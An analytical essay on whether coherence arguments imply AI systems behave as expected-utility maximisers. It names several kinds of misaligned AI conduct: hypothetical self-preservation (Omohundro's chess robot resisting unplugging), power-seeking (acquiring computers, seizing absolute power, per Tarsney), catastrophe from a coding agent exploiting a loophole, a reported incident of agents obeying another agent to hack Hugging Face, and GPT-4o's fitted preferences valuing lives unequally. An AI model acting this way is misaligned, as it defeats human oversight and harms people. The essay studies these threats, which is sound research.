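In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates the argument with pizza. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and is about to get a mushroom slice.

1. The customer pays a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple.
2. The seller offers onions instead of pineapple at no charge, and the customer accepts.
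3. The seller offers mushrooms instead of onions, and the customer accepts again.

The customer now has the original slice and a penny less. The seller can repeat the trades until the customer runs out of pennies, which is why this is called a money pump. Any of the six consistent rankings of the toppings would have prevented the loss, so the argument doesn't show which topping the customer should like best.

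The same reasoning applies to quantities. Yudkowsky's Alice has eight apples and an orange. She gives eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with an orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two for one and three for the other. The reasoning also applies to probabilities. Someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that returns $1 on tails. Together, the bets cost $1.30 and return $1 however the coin lands.

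The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave reasons to expect machines to follow this advice. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that rivals in a market profit by finding each other's irrationalities, and that natural selection does something similar to animals. Markets and natural selection act only on weaknesses that others already exploit. A machine that can rewrite its own program could look for every possible weakness and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. If it carried on to the limit, it would become a perfect optimiser.

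Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a machine much more intelligent than we are may look coherent to us because we can't see its remaining mistakes. That may be true, but it wouldn't by itself let us predict what the machine will do, just as a person who can't see a grandmaster's mistakes can't predict the grandmaster's moves.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

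The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem supports the general claim. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he points out that results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's derive a utility function from conditions on preferences, but don't prove that an agent who breaks those conditions will lose anything. The pizza customer shows what can go wrong without transitivity, but completeness needs a separate argument.

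Suppose a machine runs a charity and cannot rank teaching people to read against helping people live to sixty. It prefers teaching three people to read over teaching two, but it has no preference between either of these and helping two people live to sixty.

1. The machine has a plan that will teach three people to read. Someone offers to swap it for a plan that will let two people live to sixty. The machine has no preference, so it may accept.
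2. Someone then offers to swap that plan for one that will teach two people to read. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

It now has two readers when it could have kept three. It can avoid this loss just by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down, without having to rank readers against long lives. It gave up three readers in the first step, so it refuses two in the second and ends with two people living to sixty. By its own standards, that outcome is neither better nor worse than what it started with.

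The rule requires the machine to remember what it turned down, so its choices depend on the past. Two machines with different pasts could therefore choose differently when facing the same offer, and both could be right. A perfect optimiser does not use such a memory, because it ranks options only by what they would now lead to. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility, though he thinks the way the argument fails can help us decide how to model advanced systems.

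John Wentworth and David Lorell made a better argument for completeness in 2023, based on missed gains instead of losses. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the charity's machine receives. One adds ten readers and removes one long life, and the other adds ten long lives and removes one reader. A machine that keeps what it has whenever it can't rank the options will refuse both. If it committed beforehand to accepting either offer, it would gain 4.5 readers and 4.5 long lives on average. It prefers that commitment by its own standards, and the missed gain matters even if nobody exploits the machine.

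A machine that makes the commitment acts as if a long life were worth between a tenth of a reader and ten readers. That narrows the gap in its preferences a good deal but does not set an exact exchange rate between the two. More offers of this kind would narrow the gap further, if the machine expects to receive them.

### Does training remove the gaps?

Whether a real system becomes coherent depends on what its training rewards. Developers adjust a system according to how it performs on the tasks they give it, so if none of those tasks contains a money pump, the system loses nothing by being vulnerable to one. Alchian made a similar point about firms, which compete only against methods actually in use. If a system does meet a pump that costs it a penny once in a thousand decisions, the average loss is a thousandth of a penny per decision, which may be less than the cost of checking.

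Developers can also train a system to keep a gap in its preferences. In 2024, Thornley and four colleagues reported an experiment with simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. Their reward system gave an agent less for repeatedly choosing episodes of the same length. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long episodes, while still collecting coins effectively within each. The aim was to build machines that won't give anything up to delay being switched off. These agents are much simpler than a capable assistant, but the result shows that training doesn't favour complete preferences under every reward system.

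Whether an agent has lost anything also depends on what it values. A traveller who flies from Memphis to New York, then to Chicago and back to Memphis, has paid to end up where they started. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline boasts of having pumped such a passenger for money, but the passenger enjoyed the trip and isn't worried. If an agent may care about whole histories instead of final positions, any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest utility to the history that occurred.

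What the coherence argument predicts therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include everything about how the agent got there, the argument applies to every agent but predicts nothing. It does make predictions if outcomes are things like pizza slices, but only about agents that care about the slices and not about the swapping. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* still concludes that there is some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This seems right for a machine with ordinary aims, which will achieve them better if it stops working against itself. AI Impacts adds that some systems may have no preferences of the relevant type, and the pressure would not affect them.

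### What follows about power

Omohundro used his argument to predict how a machine with almost any goal would behave. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It can win more with more computers, so it will try to acquire them. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if it had a different one. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he called such tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

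One objection is that people are intelligent but don't reliably behave like perfect optimisers. *AI prediction case study 5* mentions people who reject high-powered careers and the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning makes people fitter to act for Satan. The objection counts against a claim about all intelligent agents. It is less reassuring about machines, because people get tired long before they have acquired everything they could, and they can't rewrite their own minds.

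In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much an observer who knows nothing about a machine's goal can infer by assuming that the machine is a perfect optimiser. He represents this ignorance by drawing the machine's utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

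Suppose an agent with random goals faces three possible outcomes. One path lets it choose between the first two, and another lets it choose any of the three. If the third outcome is its favourite, which has a one-in-three chance, it takes the second path. Otherwise both paths are equally good and it tosses a coin. The chance that it takes the second path, which gives it more power, is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger of two sets of lotteries whenever one contains the other. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

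Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. But most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes. Path 1 lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Path 2 lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

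| Agent | Expected utility of path 1 | Expected utility of path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants to obtain the best. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents of both kinds are likely to choose. To predict which path a machine will take when these aims conflict, we need to know something about how it came by its goals.

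The prediction is firmer when the machine might gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about any outcome serves every goal. Suppose the machine values success in seizing such power at 1 and failure at 0. If it values not trying at 0.7, it tries only when the chance of success is above 70 per cent. If it values not trying at 0.1, a chance of 11 per cent is enough. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be less informative about machines in a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. He also doubts that coherence arguments justify his assumption that the machine maximises expected utility.

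### Which predictions need a perfect optimiser

Random mistakes weaken these predictions only slightly. If the agent choosing between a path with two outcomes and a path with three takes the wrong one one time in ten, it still takes the more powerful path 63 per cent of the time. Satisficing weakens the predictions more, because an agent whose standard is met by both of the first two outcomes has no reason to look for a path with a third. An agent might also dislike seizing power in itself, but an observer who knows nothing about its preferences has as much reason to expect it to like doing so.

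The chess robot needs only modest foresight to realise that it can't win games while unplugged, so even a rough and error-prone planner might well resist being unplugged. But predictions that a machine will go to any length for a small gain depend heavily on modelling it as a perfect optimiser. Suppose the robot wants ten wins and is already 99 per cent sure of getting them, and another computer would raise this to 99.9 per cent. If stealing the computer has no downside for the robot, a perfect optimiser would steal it for the extra 0.9 percentage points, while a robot satisfied with a 95 per cent chance would leave it alone.

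An imperfect optimiser may be safer than a perfect one when its objective only approximates what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a machine with a fixed objective of this kind that scores outcomes. They describe conditions under which a capable enough machine brings about a catastrophe, although random behaviour would be harmless. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent acting at random will struggle to get a single change accepted, so doing serious damage takes great competence.

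Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but scores best on the objective because of a loophole. An agent that picks the best of 100 random plans has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding the loophole, and otherwise gets a good ordinary plan. An agent that picks from ten million is almost certain to find it. Marklund and colleagues prove, for their more general model, that the right limit on capability both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Someone who modelled the limited agent as a perfect optimiser with a little noise would miss this.

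### Competence with a known failure rate

Other theorists assume that an agent makes mistakes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe an agent by two numbers instead of a utility function. The first is its failure rate δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second is its goal depth *n*, the largest number of steps a goal can have for this guarantee to hold. They don't impose the usual conditions on preferences, which they say current AI systems don't satisfy.

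Even so, they prove that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. As a simplified example, suppose we want to know how often a button opens a door. We let the agent choose between two goals: seeing the door open at most *k* times in a series of presses, or seeing it open more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, and its first move shows which one it chose. We vary *k* until the agent switches goals, then use that value to estimate how often the button works.

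This resembles offering the street vendor bets on rain and on a die, but it yields something different. Savage's method recovers the vendor's beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues recover facts about the environment, because an agent with badly wrong beliefs would fail too often to meet their definition. If an action leads to a result with probability *P*, and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

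|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result that happens half the time, the guarantees are as follows.

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 201 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 801 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds at one goal in five can have as accurate a model of its world as one that succeeds at four in five, if its goals are four times as deep. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned such a model.

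The method was tested on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The model allows the agent to make errors, but keeps many of the perfect optimiser's simplifying assumptions about the world. The theorem covers only a finite, fully observable world with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That last condition excludes all irreversible mistakes, including death. The model also cannot represent unawareness, because the states are fixed in advance.

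### What behaviour does not reveal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that it can be impossible to predict what a competent machine will do in a new setting, even after watching it for a long time and even if it maximises expected utility perfectly. They imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and knows exactly how well each works on its present patients.

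| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two fifths of patients, with good blood pressure | 1/2 | All |
| Three fifths, with poor blood pressure | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Doctors then want to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The first group's results stay the same, but nobody has seen how the second group responds to either treatment when their blood pressure is good, so the system may believe anything about that. A could succeed in 20 to 80 per cent of all patients, and B in 40 to 100 per cent. Two systems that have behaved identically until now may therefore choose different treatments. One that believes A will succeed in 80 per cent of patients and B in 40 per cent chooses A, and one that believes A will succeed in 20 per cent and B in 80 per cent chooses B.

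If 90 per cent of patients had already had good blood pressure, B would succeed in at least 90 per cent of them and A in at most 55 per cent, so we could rule out A whatever the system believed. Bellot and colleagues also allow for a system that notices a difference between options only when it exceeds some threshold. We could still rule out A if that threshold were below 35 percentage points. When something about the new setting has changed in an unknown way, we can't rule out any choice.

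The perfect optimiser is therefore less useful for prediction than it sounds. Here, imperfect optimisation widens the range of choices the machine might make, but not knowing its beliefs can be enough to leave any choice possible. Agents can also err in more than one way. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) define a perfectly rational action as the one that is in fact best, whatever the agent believes. By that standard, a vendor who stocks sunglasses because of a false belief about rain is irrational, though Savage's theory would count the choice as rational. They split a trained agent's shortfall from its training performance into a part due to changes in the environment and a part due to how well its learning generalises.

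The economist Naudé argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to small worlds, where their goals may be a less urgent concern. This reduced urgency would last only while a system stays in the world its designers modelled. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic, for example, is operating outside that world.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in existing AI systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and looked for a set of utilities, with some random variation, that would fit those answers.

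Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, preferences among three options formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each pair were settled by a coin toss. The values that larger models gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. Some of the fitted preferences were unpleasant. In those fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, one Japanese life seemed to be worth about ten American lives.

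The low rate of cycles is evidence of structure, but perhaps of less structure than it seems. A list that runs from delightful events to terrible ones contains many easy comparisons, and any system that can tell good events from bad will rank those consistently. Pooling answers across the two orders of the options hides another kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly one half on every pair, which looks like perfect indifference. Mazeika and colleagues thought that models do use such a habit to express indifference when forced to choose.

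It may also express a gap, as in the charity's machine. A simple test is to add a fourth reader to the choice between three new readers and two long lives. A model that was indifferent should now prefer the readers, but a model with a gap may still prefer neither option.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences leading models express can change with small differences in how a question is presented, which would not happen with a perfect optimiser. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models act on their stated preferences. They found that in open-ended questions the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but far less often than the theory requires.

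### Systematic and inconsistent mistakes

Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) whether capable models fail by pursuing the wrong thing consistently or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They called the share due to variance the model's incoherence:

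incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. As the models spent longer reasoning or acting, a larger share of their errors came from variance. The effect of size was mixed, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that failures of future systems on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

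This kind of ratio needs careful reading. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A small model is equally likely to answer 80 or 90, and a large model is equally likely to answer 95 or 103.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 225 | 25 | 250 | 10% |
| Large model | 1 | 16 | 17 | 94% |

The large model is better in both respects but has much higher incoherence. So a machine's incoherence can rise even as it gets closer to perfect optimisation every year. Still, the finding counts against the expectation that remaining errors will be mainly systematic. The measure also compares answers with what the task setter wanted, so a machine that pursued some other goal by a different route each time would have high variance too.

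Another measure of a model's reliability is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could complete tasks of 16 hours or more at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only tasks of about 3 hours at 80 per cent. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

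The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that such figures might reflect a constant risk of failure for each hour of the task. If so, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours. The reported 3 hours is shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. With a constant risk, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

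These horizons show that capable systems often fail, but not whether they fail because they lack certain skills or beliefs or because they make slips. A model with a success rate of 50 per cent might lack what it needs for half the tasks and always succeed at the rest, or it might make slips that cause it to fail at each task half the time.

### Telling the agents apart

Researchers can distinguish random slips from settled false beliefs by running each task several times. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its errors are independent slips, the majority answer from three attempts will be right 78 per cent of the time. If it has a settled false belief about 30 per cent of the questions, the majority answer will still be right only 70 per cent of the time. Most of the measurements described here come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they need repeating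 on the systems of autumn 2026, and on tasks that take days.

The perfect-optimiser model would gain support if utilities fitted to an agent's answers also predicted its behaviour in new formats and when its choices had real consequences. The agent's failures should also become more alike across attempts as it becomes more capable, because they would come from wrong beliefs or an unwanted goal. The model with a failure rate and a goal depth would do better if success kept falling as tasks got longer and the failures did not tend towards any particular outcome. Incomplete preferences would be the better description if small bonuses often failed to change the agent's choice but it still refused any option worse than one it had given up.

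Machines may also fail to keep one goal for long enough to maximise it. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human. One could say that their real goal was to do what messages from other agents asked. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the same agent different messages in a sealed test environment. If each copy pursued whatever its message asked, a fixed utility function over events in the world would predict their behaviour badly.

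Omohundro's claim allows the most direct test. Researchers could give an agent circular preferences that nobody is exploiting, the means to edit its own instructions, and a task unrelated to either. If more capable agents made their preferences consistent without being asked, the pressure towards coherence would not depend on exploitation. If they did so only after a trader began to exploit them, they would be behaving more like Alchian's firms.
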